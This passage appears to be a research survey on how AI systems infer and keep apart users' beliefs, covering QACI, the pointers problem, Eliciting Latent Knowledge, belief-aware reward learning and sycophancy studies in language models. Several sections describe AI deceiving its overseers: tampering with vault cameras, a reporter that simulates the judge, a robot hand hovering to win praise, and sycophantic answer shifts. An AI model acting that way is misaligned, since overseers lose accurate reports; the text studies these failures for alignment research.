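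Kosoy and Appel thought the most likely explanation was that people aren't perfect physicalists. They also considered that something might be wrong with the theory, or that people should accept the consequences. A non-monotonic version appeared in April 2025, and Kosoy has added a note to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describing the solution as "seemingly satisfactory". She and her colleagues now call the theory Formal Computational Realism and the alignment proposal Computational Superimitation.

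In an optional extension of the proposal, an assistant that remains unsure who its user is infers each candidate's prior as well as her utility function. It then looks for a policy that is a fair bargain between the candidates, with each judging the policy by her own beliefs. The extension uses P_H directly, so it relies less on the agreement conjecture, but the assistant has to separate beliefs from wants more carefully. Kosoy suggests recovering only the product of the prior and the utility function to avoid ambiguities like the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

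None of this is close to working software. Kosoy describes the 2023 version as an informal model, to be followed by a rigorous toy model and then more realistic ones. Her husband, Marcus Ogren, commented that it matters mainly as a proof of concept and that he expects better ideas to follow. Kosoy has since said that she hopes to build a superintelligent system on the proposal or a successor, but only after much more theoretical work and tests on scaled-down models, and only when she can't wait longer because other projects are about to produce an unaligned system.

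### Finding the user through a passage of text

A rival proposal, the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), tries to locate the user without testing anything for agency. It was proposed partly because it is hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would pick out the part of a user's mind that people would want an assistant to serve.

Suppose Ines saves a question on her computer in the morning and an answer in the evening. The assistant uses both texts to locate that day in its model of the world. It works out what the evening's text would have been if the morning's text had been different. For example, it could replace her question with "Which of these two plans should the assistant follow?" and let the answer she would have written decide its goal. The user is whoever turned the question into the answer, and the assistant can't tamper with her because the day is already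 over.

The difficult step is finding the text in a world made of particles. According to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, a "carver" function splits a world into the piece of data and everything else. It also provides a way to extract the corresponding data from any other world and replace it with different data. The extraction almost always returns garbage. The hope is that a carving that works for both the question and the answer will succeed often enough to stand out from the noise.

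A long passage is very unlikely to occur twice by chance, but computers make copies. If Ines's question is also in a backup and the assistant considers changing only that copy, what she read stays the same, so the assistant would conclude that she gives the same answer to every question. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists the "blob location problem" as a separate topic. Leake and Persson give a full mathematical statement of the proposal in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, and believe it includes most of the critical details.

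QACI is also vulnerable to the simulated sender. One reader objected that, for any stream of data the user might produce, aliens somewhere could be faking the whole scenario. If a carving picked out their fake, the aliens could write the answers.

The two proposals also obtain different things from the user. PreDCA attributes a utility function to her, including wants she has never put into words. QACI obtains an answer in her own words, possibly with her reasons and doubts, but it still relies on the reporting assumption. If Ines would have misread the question or given up at lunchtime, the assistant would take its goal from whatever she had written by the evening.

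## Keeping the user's beliefs apart from the assistant's picture of them

After an assistant has identified its user, it still has to keep its own picture of the world separate from its estimate of hers. Ruth's assistant could mistake its own forecast for what she expected, or her expectation for the truth, but both pictures contained rain. Keeping the two separate is harder when the user's picture contains things that the assistant's does not.

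### A lamp for a ghost

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people's utilities depend mostly on *latent variables*, which are quantities in a person's picture of the world that she never observes directly. People see light and hear sound, but they care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, all of which they infer. Some of the latent variables they care about may match nothing in the world.

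His example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose Ruth leaves a lamp lit every night for her grandfather's ghost. Her credence that the ghost exists and likes the lamp is 0.9, a contented ghost is worth 10 to her, and the electricity costs her 1. By her own beliefs, the lamp scores 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. The assistant that runs her house has no ghosts in its model, so her utility function is missing an input. If the assistant substitutes "no ghost", the lamp scores −1 and it switches the lamp off. If it substitutes "Ruth thinks the ghost is content", it can switch the lamp off and still score the full 10 by assuring her that the ghost is fine. But Ruth wants the ghost to actually be content, not just to believe that it is.

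The second substitution also causes trouble when nobody doubts that the thing exists. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world a genocide is under way in a country the pictures hardly show, so she ranks that world as high as the others. She gives a low rank only to worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that she wants killings kept out of the news. Asking her to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't fix this, because she can't work out all their consequences, her predictions may be wrong, and she may have no concept for the action, as premodern people had none for genetic engineering.

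She also cannot always find out afterwards whether she got what she wanted. Someone might pay to have her name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If an engineer leaves the name off, she will never know, even though she would mind.

An assistant that plans with the user's picture of the world inherits her mistakes, but if it plans with its own, her utility function may not be defined. Wentworth assumes that neither the assistant nor its designers can look at her picture directly. They have to infer it from her behaviour, her unreliable introspection and perhaps a physical description of her brain. He still thinks that many latent variables in her picture have counterparts that an observer could find. For example, examining one tree helps to predict what the next will be like, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice the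 pattern that people call "tree". Ghosts and perpetual motion machines have no such counterpart.

### Planning inside the user's picture

Demski replied that the user herself has no reason to want her utility function translated. From her point of view, the assistant should plan by her beliefs, as it would under policy alignment. Her utility function then stays within the picture of the world in which it makes sense, and Ruth's lamp stays on.

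He means the beliefs she would endorse on reflection, not whatever beliefs an observer could extract from her behaviour, which may be muddled. People sometimes learn that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about better and worse ways to adjust. If everything Ruth thinks about honesty and family duty rests on a belief in ghosts, she might not trust her first reaction to learning that there are none. The assistant would have to learn how she thinks such a revision should go. This requires more access to her concepts than Wentworth's problem did, because she may never have worked out a standard for revising them.

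Demski uses depression as a more everyday example of the problem. Suppose people think of depression as one condition, while the assistant models it as a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, with no single variable for the condition. The assistant shouldn't aim to convince people that they are cured, and it shouldn't discard its more detailed model. Demski points out that a user can believe the assistant's estimate of how depressed someone is to be more accurate than her own, as she might believe of a distinguished psychiatrist's. The test is whether she expects the assistant's estimate to match the condition. If the test were whether it matched her own estimate, the assistant could pass by fooling her.

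Wentworth agreed with much of this but thought a general method for matching concepts is probably possible, provided it can return an error, rather than a wrong match, for something like a ghost. How much the disagreement matters depends on how many of a user's important concepts would produce errors, which examples about ghosts can't show.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* proposed a formal compromise that models the user as a learner with one loose, fixed picture of the world and many detailed hypotheses that refine it. Each hypothesis includes a map from its own states to states of the loose picture, and rewards are assigned to the states of the loose picture. Suppose Nadia's loose picture includes only whether a tree is alive or dead. One hypothesis describes trees by the flow of sap and another by the state of their cells, but each specifies which of its states count as a living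 tree. She can be wrong about the details and still have a well-defined wish for living trees. The drawback is that every hypothesis has to fit the loose picture, so if that picture includes ghosts, something in each hypothesis must count as a ghost.

The reviewer agreed with Demski that the assistant should use the user's prior. The assistant could still do better than the user, because it has different inputs and outputs, including a computer it can program, which in effect gives it a richer set of hypotheses.

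### The diamond and the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is about the opposite leak, in which a system reports what a person would believe instead of what is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A part called the *predictor* takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose videos look best. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, even though the video doesn't show it.

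The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. To show why it might not, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human judge each reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows mark which variables depend on which and probabilities specify how. The Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for the report's title) describes two reporters that training could produce. The *direct translator* maps the predictor's variables onto the judge's to get the answer. The *human simulator* infers what the judge would conclude from the predicted video alone.

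| What happens | Judge's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose the judge thinks that a theft succeeds on 1 night in 100 and that 1 thief in 100 would leave a fake good enough to fool the camera. After she sees a diamond on the video, her credence that it is real is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.0001), or about 0.9999. The simulator reports that confidence even when the predictor's own variables make the theft practically certain. All the training data comes from the first two rows of the table, and both reporters answer those cases perfectly. If the data also includes a few cases from the third row, labeled with the judge's wrong answers, the simulator scores better than the other reporter.

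The simulator produces an estimate of P_H, which is useful in itself but does damage when it is presented as an answer about the world. A designer can test fairly easily for the other leak, in which the assistant substitutes its own knowledge for the user's belief. She can find or create people with false beliefs, as Soares and colleagues did with their swapped legends, and an assistant with this leak will get those beliefs wrong. She can also stage a few thefts with her own fakes and train the reporter on those, but a reporter that simulates a judge who knows about the staged thefts would fit the data too, and it would still miss any trick that no person had thought of.

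The argument requires very little access to the user's concepts. It assumes that some map between the two networks exists, that nobody can write it down, and that people can only supply answers. It is also a worst-case argument, because Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Their example therefore shows only that good answers on easy questions don't rule out a human simulator, not that real systems become one.

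The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes one based on the fact that a simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. Designers could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers. If the judge would be 80% confident that the diamond is there, the reporter would say "yes" in 80% of such cases and "no" in the rest. Its answers would vary, but the variation wouldn't depend on whether the diamond had been stolen.

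Later work has mostly studied real models. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small language model that answered "yes" to every question on a balanced test, and so scored 50%. A simple classifier using the model's internal states got 89.8% right, which shows that a model can contain information its answers don't reveal. But the classifier was trained on correct answers, which nobody has for a theft that people can't detect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the best models, one stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive value of a belief inferred from many responses. This is evidence of consistency, but a consistent human simulator could pass the same check.

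*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model with information about how good the oversight is, across a range from weak to strong. When the model is in use, its designers can ask for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would approve. The method relies on the model extrapolating from better judges to an ideal one. However, a reporter that simulates ever better human judges would look the same as one that extrapolates this way, over the range that people can test.

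### Praise for a grasp that never happened

An assistant that learns from feedback can use an estimate of the evaluator's beliefs without mistaking it for the truth. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only hovering between the ball and the camera, and they rewarded that too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such rewards as responses to what the evaluator *believed* had happened.

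Suppose an evaluator rates two videos of the same hovering hand:

| Camera | What the hand does | What the evaluator believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front | Hovers | It grasps the ball | 10 |
| At the side | Hovers | It hovers | 0 |

A system that matches ratings to actual behaviour has two conflicting ratings for hovering. It estimates the value of hovering at about 5, or at 9 if nine in ten videos are filmed from the front, and learns to hover. A system that also uses the evaluator's beliefs infers that grasping is worth 10 and hovering 0, even though the hand never performed a grasp.

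The general version describes behaviour by *features*, such as "grasps" and "hovers", each present to some degree. Let λ_f(b) be how strongly feature f is really present in behaviour b, ε_f(v) how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after seeing video v, and R_f how much she likes it. Then

Value of a behaviour: G(b) = Σ λ_f(b) × R_f

Rating of a video: G_O(v) = Σ ε_f(v) × R_f

with both sums over all features. A *human belief model* consists of the list of features, the real strengths λ, the believed strengths ε, and any limits on what R could be. Lang and Forré assume that the designer knows all of this and the ratings, and has to work out only R. This reverses the Lunar Lander study, which took the goal as known and inferred the players' beliefs.

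If the evaluator had seen only the front view, the system would know that grasping is worth 10, but hovering could be worth anything. Lang and Forré call what remains open the *ambiguity* and show that it equals

Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here E turns rewards into ratings, and Λ turns rewards into the values of behaviours. The set ker(E) contains the changes to the rewards that leave every rating the same, and V contains the rewards the designer considers possible. The ambiguity is therefore every difference in value that could not have shown up in the ratings.

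The ambiguity disappears if the features of each possible behaviour are a weighted sum of features that the evaluator believed she saw in the videos. The behaviour's value is then the same weighted sum of her ratings. If the designer knows nothing in advance about R, this is the only way to remove every ambiguity. Lang and Forré call such a belief model *complete*.

In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories, each with a known mix of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. One story scores 1 for non-linear storytelling and 1 for moral lessons, and she rates it 1. Another scores 3 and 2 on the same features, and she rates it 4. Those two ratings imply that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 to her and moral lessons −1. Her ratings of the other two stories show that scariness is worth 1 and rule-breaking −2. Four ratings are enough to predict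 how she would rate any story, as long as these four features are all she cares about.

A system can learn what evaluators value even if they don't understand everything they see. Suppose a programmer gives a working program a rating of 5 because she doesn't notice its security hole. If she never notices a hole in any program, her ratings are compatible with her liking security holes, and a system could learn to add them. But suppose she also gives −15 to a working program with an obvious hole. The hole must have lowered her rating by 20, so the system can infer that the first program also deserves −15, even though she still hasn't noticed its hole.

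These results depend heavily on knowing the belief model. Lang and Forré acknowledge that some belief model always fits, such as one with a single feature called "goodness". But a designer who knew how much goodness each behaviour contained would already know the evaluator's values, so the approach helps only where her beliefs are easier to learn than her values. It also assumes that she can give exact ratings and that her values are sums over features.

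### Covering concepts nobody has listed

No designer has a full list of an evaluator's concepts, so Lang and Forré introduce a weaker requirement. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the other allows. If the designer's model is complete and covers the evaluator's true model, any rewards in the designer's model that reproduce her ratings give the correct value for every behaviour.

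Suppose the robot's designer has no feature for "grasps", only "left finger touches the ball" and "right finger touches the ball". For the evaluator, a grasp is half one and half the other, so a full grasp worth 10 becomes 5 for each finger. The designer doesn't need to know that the evaluator has this concept, as long as a linear translation exists from the designer's features to hers. The same translation must also work for her beliefs, so for the misleading front view, the designer's model has to represent her as believing that both fingers touch the ball.

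A covering model can leave more ambiguity than the true one. Suppose the evaluator only ever sees what she believes are full grasps. Rewards of 10 for the left finger and 0 for the right then fit her ratings as well as 5 for each, so touching the ball with the left finger alone could be worth 10 or 5. Under the true model it is worth 5, because she considers it half a grasp. To resolve this, the designer needs either more varied videos or some prior knowledge.

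Lang and Forré use a simple example to show how prior knowledge can help. A hand and a button are in a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator watches from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower. A model could make a press worth 1 more in one position and 1 less in its mirror image without changing any rating. This ambiguity disappears once the designer assumes that orientation doesn't matter to the evaluator and that only presses can earn a reward.

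In practice, they suggest taking the features from inside a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in such models' internal states, so a linear translation to an evaluator's concepts may exist even if nobody writes it down. The system would use two versions of the model. One receives only what the evaluator sees and should represent it as she does. The designer trains a linear readout on this version's internal states to predict her ratings, then attaches the same readout to the other version, which receives information about everything that happened, and uses the result as the reward.

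The difficult part is giving the first version the evaluator's misunderstandings. If it recognises that the hand in the front view is hovering, the readout attaches her praise to hovering, and the original mistake returns. Lang and Forré offer three ideas:

- Choose tasks where the evaluator's view simply lacks the crucial information, so that a more capable model can't recover it from that view either.
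- Prompt or fine-tune the model to think like a typical human evaluator.
- Use an earlier, less capable version of the model from partway through its training.

They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they haven't tested it. The first idea is the safest but covers the fewest cases. For the second, they note that a model whose outputs imitate people may not imitate them in its internal states, since classifiers can sometimes detect from those states that a statement the model outputs is false. An early version of a model will certainly have blind spots, but they may differ from the evaluator's. The proposal thus requires a model that shares the user's errors, though not a list of her concepts.

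### What people think the car can do

Evaluators also have beliefs about what an AI will do after the video ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies how these beliefs affect *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pieces of behaviour and a system learns from their choices. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves.

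They model a person's choice as depending on how good each action would be if the AI then behaved as she expects. Suppose a risky action gains 10 if the AI handles the next step well and loses 10 if it doesn't, while a safe action is worth 0. Someone who thinks the AI will succeed 90% of the time values the risky action at 8 and prefers it. If the AI really succeeds 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −2, and an AI that learns from her choice will learn to prefer the worse action.

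Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs change people's preferences. They recruited 259 people online and divided them at random into three groups. One group saw a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed the law and overtook safely. Another saw the car drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving.

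After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 146 participants and balanced the groups at 46 each. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that they are less cautious. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

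The random assignment makes it likely that the videos caused the difference, but the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence and left out over 40% of the participants. Seeing a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. However, GPT-4's ratings of the participants' written comments suggest that those who saw the crash thought less of the car's abilities.

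Dandekar and colleagues also prove that, in a simple case where a person's belief about the value of one action is off by δ, the trained system loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. With γ = 0.9, an error of 2 could lead to a loss of up to 20. In a simulated grid with cliffs, they varied how often the AI slipped and how often the simulated evaluator thought it did. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, but when the AI slipped 10% of the time, an evaluator who expected no slips led to an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for one who expected the true rate.

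This approach requires no map of the user's concepts, because the researchers chose one belief to study and changed it with a video. Lang and Forré's method would need that belief among its features. Suppose someone prefers the slower clip because she expects the car to crash, but the belief model covers only what she thinks happened in the clip. The method would infer that she dislikes speed, so a later car would still drive slowly even though it was safer.

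Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about an AI's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. Correcting an evaluator's beliefs this way is simpler than modelling her mistakes, but someone has to choose what she sees. If the assistant chooses, it can influence the feedback it learns from.

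## What language models infer about their users' beliefs

The driving experiment changed people's beliefs with a video. A language model, the kind of system behind most chat assistants, can infer its users' beliefs only from what they type. Its developers train it to continue text and to give answers that people rate highly. This training might produce something that works like a record of what the user believes, though the developers don't build in a separate one.

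A model's reply can fit its user's beliefs even if the model has no internal record of them. Suppose Ruth tells a chat assistant that she has packed sunscreen for tomorrow, and its reply assumes that she expects sun. The model may have an internal estimate of her credence that it will be sunny. It may only be responding to the word "sunscreen", which often appears near "sun" in text. Or it may have its own information suggesting a sunny day, and have used its own probability, P_A, in place of hers, P_H. A test can separate these explanations only if it includes cases where they predict different replies.

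### Decoding the user model

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce looked for the *user model*, whatever a language model represents internally about the person it is talking to. In their example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, as if the user were French.

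Choi and colleagues check a decoded user model against a *revealed belief*, which is what the language model's replies assume about the user. To find it, they add questions whose answers depend on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence, and have a second language model judge what the replies assume. They don't use the truth about the user, because the language model may have guessed wrong, and its wrong guess is what affects its replies. This method infers the assistant's beliefs from its behaviour, as one might infer a user's, and has a familiar weakness. Choi and colleagues concede that their tests don't identify a unique representation, and that a "true" one may not be well defined.

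They built two datasets and borrowed a third:

- *SynthSys* covers 80 attributes, such as how often the user exercises. Each example pairs a hidden instruction that reveals the attribute ("someone who fits in exercise a few times each month") with a question whose answer depends on it, such as how many calories to eat. The researchers kept an example only if the model's revealed belief matched the intended value. This left about 79,000 examples for the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 110,000 for the version with 70 billion.
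- *SelfDescribe* has 4,000 first-person messages, before filtering, that hint at the user's gender, country, occupation or religion. One user can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi stew.
- *PRISM* contains real conversations with chatbots, along with survey answers from the people who took part.

The decoder is a copy of the language model, fine-tuned to answer questions about the original's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. In training, the decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it couldn't read the hidden instruction directly. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the method and reported that it beat linear probes by an average of 32.2 percentage points at extracting facts about a subject. A *linear probe* is a much simpler classifier that adds up activations with fixed weights.

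On PRISM, the decoder for the smaller Llama identified users' gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, which was better than a linear probe trained on the users' true genders. For the larger Llama, the decoder was right 47% of the time, while direct questions got the right answer 26% of the time in free text and 6% in multiple choice. If few users gave an answer other than male or female, random guessing would do about as well as this decoder. Direct questions often worked well for less sensitive attributes, so their low scores here probably reflect a tendency to avoid stating a guess about a user's gender.

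These scores alone don't show that the language model had inferred anything. Activations carry information about the words in the message, so a decoder could detect the mention of kimchi and infer "South Korea" by itself. The decoder's answers match the model's revealed beliefs more closely than they match the truth, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, since a decoder copied from the model would probably share its stereotypes and make the same wrong guesses.

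Changing the activations is a better test. Choi and colleagues adjusted them in 20 small steps until the decoder's answer changed, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, then put them back into the language model and looked at its replies. When the decoder was connected to every layer of the model, the replies mostly shifted to the new value too. When it was connected to one middle layer, the decoder's answers changed but the model's replies changed much less, even though the two decoders had been about equally accurate. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general data was also almost perfectly accurate on SelfDescribe but much worse for steering the model. A decoder's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it has found what the model uses.

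The researchers also made edits without the decoder's help. They traced which neurons most influenced the country that the smaller Llama named in a user's imaginary biography, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening the neurons for France made the model more likely to write "France", and the decoder's answers shifted the same way, although nobody had trained it on such edits. This is the study's best evidence that the decoder tracks something that affects behaviour. But the edits could have the same effect if the neurons represented France in general rather than the user's nationality.

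The study also reports mainly on users' demographic attributes rather than their beliefs, although its definition of a user attribute includes knowledge of a particular fact. Knowing that Ruth lives in a rainy country might help an assistant form a prior about her forecasts, but it wouldn't reveal that she had looked at a clear sky this afternoon. Both versions of Llama date from 2024. The method needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't apply it to models that companies offer only as a service.

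### Asking a model what the user believes

A simpler test is to state a false belief and see whether the model acknowledges it. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a study in which Suzgun, Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. They classed GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and all later models as newer.

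| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at verifying true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy at verifying false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| How much less likely they were to acknowledge "I believe that..." when the belief was false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Loss of accuracy on "Mary believes that..." when the belief was false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou describes telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. The reply requests more context and explains that the idea is a myth, but doesn't give 10% as his belief. Zou concludes that current systems lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user, and adds that models designed for longer reasoning were still inconsistent.

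The newer models attributed false beliefs to Mary almost as reliably as true ones, so they could handle the idea of a false belief. They had trouble when the belief was the user's, which suggests a narrower explanation. According to Nature Asia, the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief, as developers might train a chat assistant to do when someone repeats a myth. The reply then reflects the model's own view of the facts instead of the user's belief, but the model's activations might still represent that belief correctly.

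Success on this test would also be weak evidence of a user model, because in Zou's example the answer is in the user's own message, and a program that copied the number back would pass. But the test does measure an ability that an assistant needs. If Ruth says she believes her umbrella is in the car and the assistant can only tell her that it isn't, the assistant will struggle to explain to others why she went to the car. The study came out in November 2025, so it covers no models released in 2026.

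### Noor's milk and Anna's cup

Looking inside a model can show whether it represents a belief that it doesn't report. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used short stories to test this. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers trained linear probes on the *attention heads* of Mistral-7B, the parts of the model that move information between positions in the text. They trained one set of probes to predict whether a statement about the milk was true, and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

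Many attention heads encoded what was actually true. Most predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. The model's answers were also biased towards the truth. When asked what a character believed, it was right 95% of the time if the belief was true and 33% if it was false. Guessing between the two options would give 50%. This is what we'd expect if the model's own view influenced its answers about other people.

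Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction that the probes associated with the character believing a false statement. Accuracy on false beliefs rose to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%. A push in a random direction left accuracy on false beliefs at 33%. Part of the gain may come from a general bias towards saying that characters are mistaken, which would explain the fall on true beliefs. But the model also got both versions right in more stories (58%, up from 31%), which required it to respond to whether the character saw the swap.

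The same paper reports how well models inferred a character's belief from her actions in a story, which is a form of inverse planning. GPT-4 was right for 86% of true beliefs but only 53% of false ones. When the story described what the character had perceived, the figures were 99% and 98%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and a current model might do much better.

Both versions of Noor's story contain a strong cue. One, for example, says that she "does not see" the swap. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, took more care to rule out such shortcuts. In a typical item, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. The model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Both colours appear in the text, so the model can't pass by repeating the only colour it has read. The order of the sentences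 also varies, so it can't rely on the last sentence.

Their method swaps small parts of the activations between texts. If a part from a text about a red cup, placed into a text about a blue one, changes the answer from "blue" to "red", that part carries the colour. They found two mechanisms:

- A *value slot* holds the colour, whether it is Anna's or the real one. In versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 to 14 billion parameters, a slot that the researchers found using questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87–95% of its full effect.
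- A *router* at the end of the question selects which colour the model reports. The researchers took the router from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. Inserting it made the model switch from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, in every case, and never brought in the colour from the other text.

Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%. Removing the reality router reduced its accuracy on factual questions from 100% to 2%. Neither router could do much of what the other did. This is good evidence that these models use something other than a simple cue in the text to separate a character's belief from the facts.

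It also suggests how leakage could happen. The slot doesn't determine whose colour it holds, so the separation depends on the router. When the question was just "The cup is", the models usually completed it with the real colour. If a question about someone's belief failed to activate the belief router, the model could therefore answer with the facts instead.

Some of the models could also infer a belief from what a character had seen. In one version, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. The three models with 3 billion parameters failed this task or relied on the order of events. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors, but the researchers could test only their answers, not their activations.

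*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) notes that earlier research on these mechanisms used third-person narratives, like the stories about Anna and Carol. It studies conversations with several turns, where the beliefs are the user's own. The difference matters because Suzgun and colleagues found that models that can keep Mary's false beliefs apart from the facts may still fail to do so when the user holds the false belief.

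### When the user's belief changes the model's answer

The opposite leak, which researchers call *sycophancy*, occurs when the user's belief changes the model's own answer, as when Ruth's assistant lowered its forecast because she said it looked dry. Agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy, because the model and the user may already share a view. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore defines sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the user stating a belief, and compares prompts that differ only in that belief.

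The definition still counts some sensible changes as sycophancy, since a user's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate sensible changes from sycophantic ones by asking a model for a probability under three conditions. One prompt contains no opinion, one says that someone else expects a certain outcome, and one says that the user expects it. If the probability shifts more when the opinion is the user's than when it is someone else's, the extra shift counts as sycophancy.

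Atwell and colleagues also check the probabilities against Bayes' rule, using the model's own numbers. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of ending in a deal, and gives a friendly opening a probability of 0.6 if there will be a deal and 0.2 if there won't. After a friendly opening, its probability of a deal should be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Suppose its actual estimate is 0.65 with no opinion in the prompt, 0.68 when a third party expects a deal and 0.73 when the user does. The user's opinion then shifts the estimate by 0.05 more than the third party's, and this extra shift brings it closer to 0.75. If the estimate had started at 0.80, a similar shift would have moved it further away. The researchers found sycophantic shifts across several models in tasks on forecasting conversations, morality and cultural norms. These shifts could reduce the error of a model that responded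 too weakly to evidence, but in most cases they significantly increased the error of models that responded too strongly.

The user in these prompts gives an opinion but no number, so the experiment can't show whether a model could plan using a probability the user states. A test could give the model a forecast with a 90% chance of frost, have Nadia put the chance at 20%, and ask for a plan that follows her beliefs. If she changed her number, the plan should change only when the new number made a different plan better. The model's own forecast should change only to the extent that her opinion was good evidence.

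Users' false beliefs about facts also have large effects on models' answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models on questions based on online searches. When the models reasoned before answering, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to match a false belief the user stated. Telling Qwen not to be sycophantic raised its share of correct answers by at most 7.2 percentage points. Some of the changes in uncertain answers could be ordinary learning from a bad source, since someone with no firm view might reasonably accept another person's word.

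In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that much sycophancy is of this kind. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly, added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim.

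The models often adopted the wrong answer regardless of who made the claim. They followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but far less often than an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. They were also more likely to follow a source when the prompt stated a higher percentage for its past accuracy. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

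These results suggest that the models mostly treat the user's belief as another claim in the text. The small advantage over a neutral third party could reflect an effect specific to the user, but that effect needn't involve a detailed picture of her. The models could just give more weight to sentences that begin with "I think".

Sycophancy could also be an attempt to please the person reading the answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The false belief shifted the answers by similar amounts in both cases, though a separate check showed that the models could use information about their audience. In both cases, the researchers also told the models that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have removed much of the reason to please the user even when she would read the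 answer.

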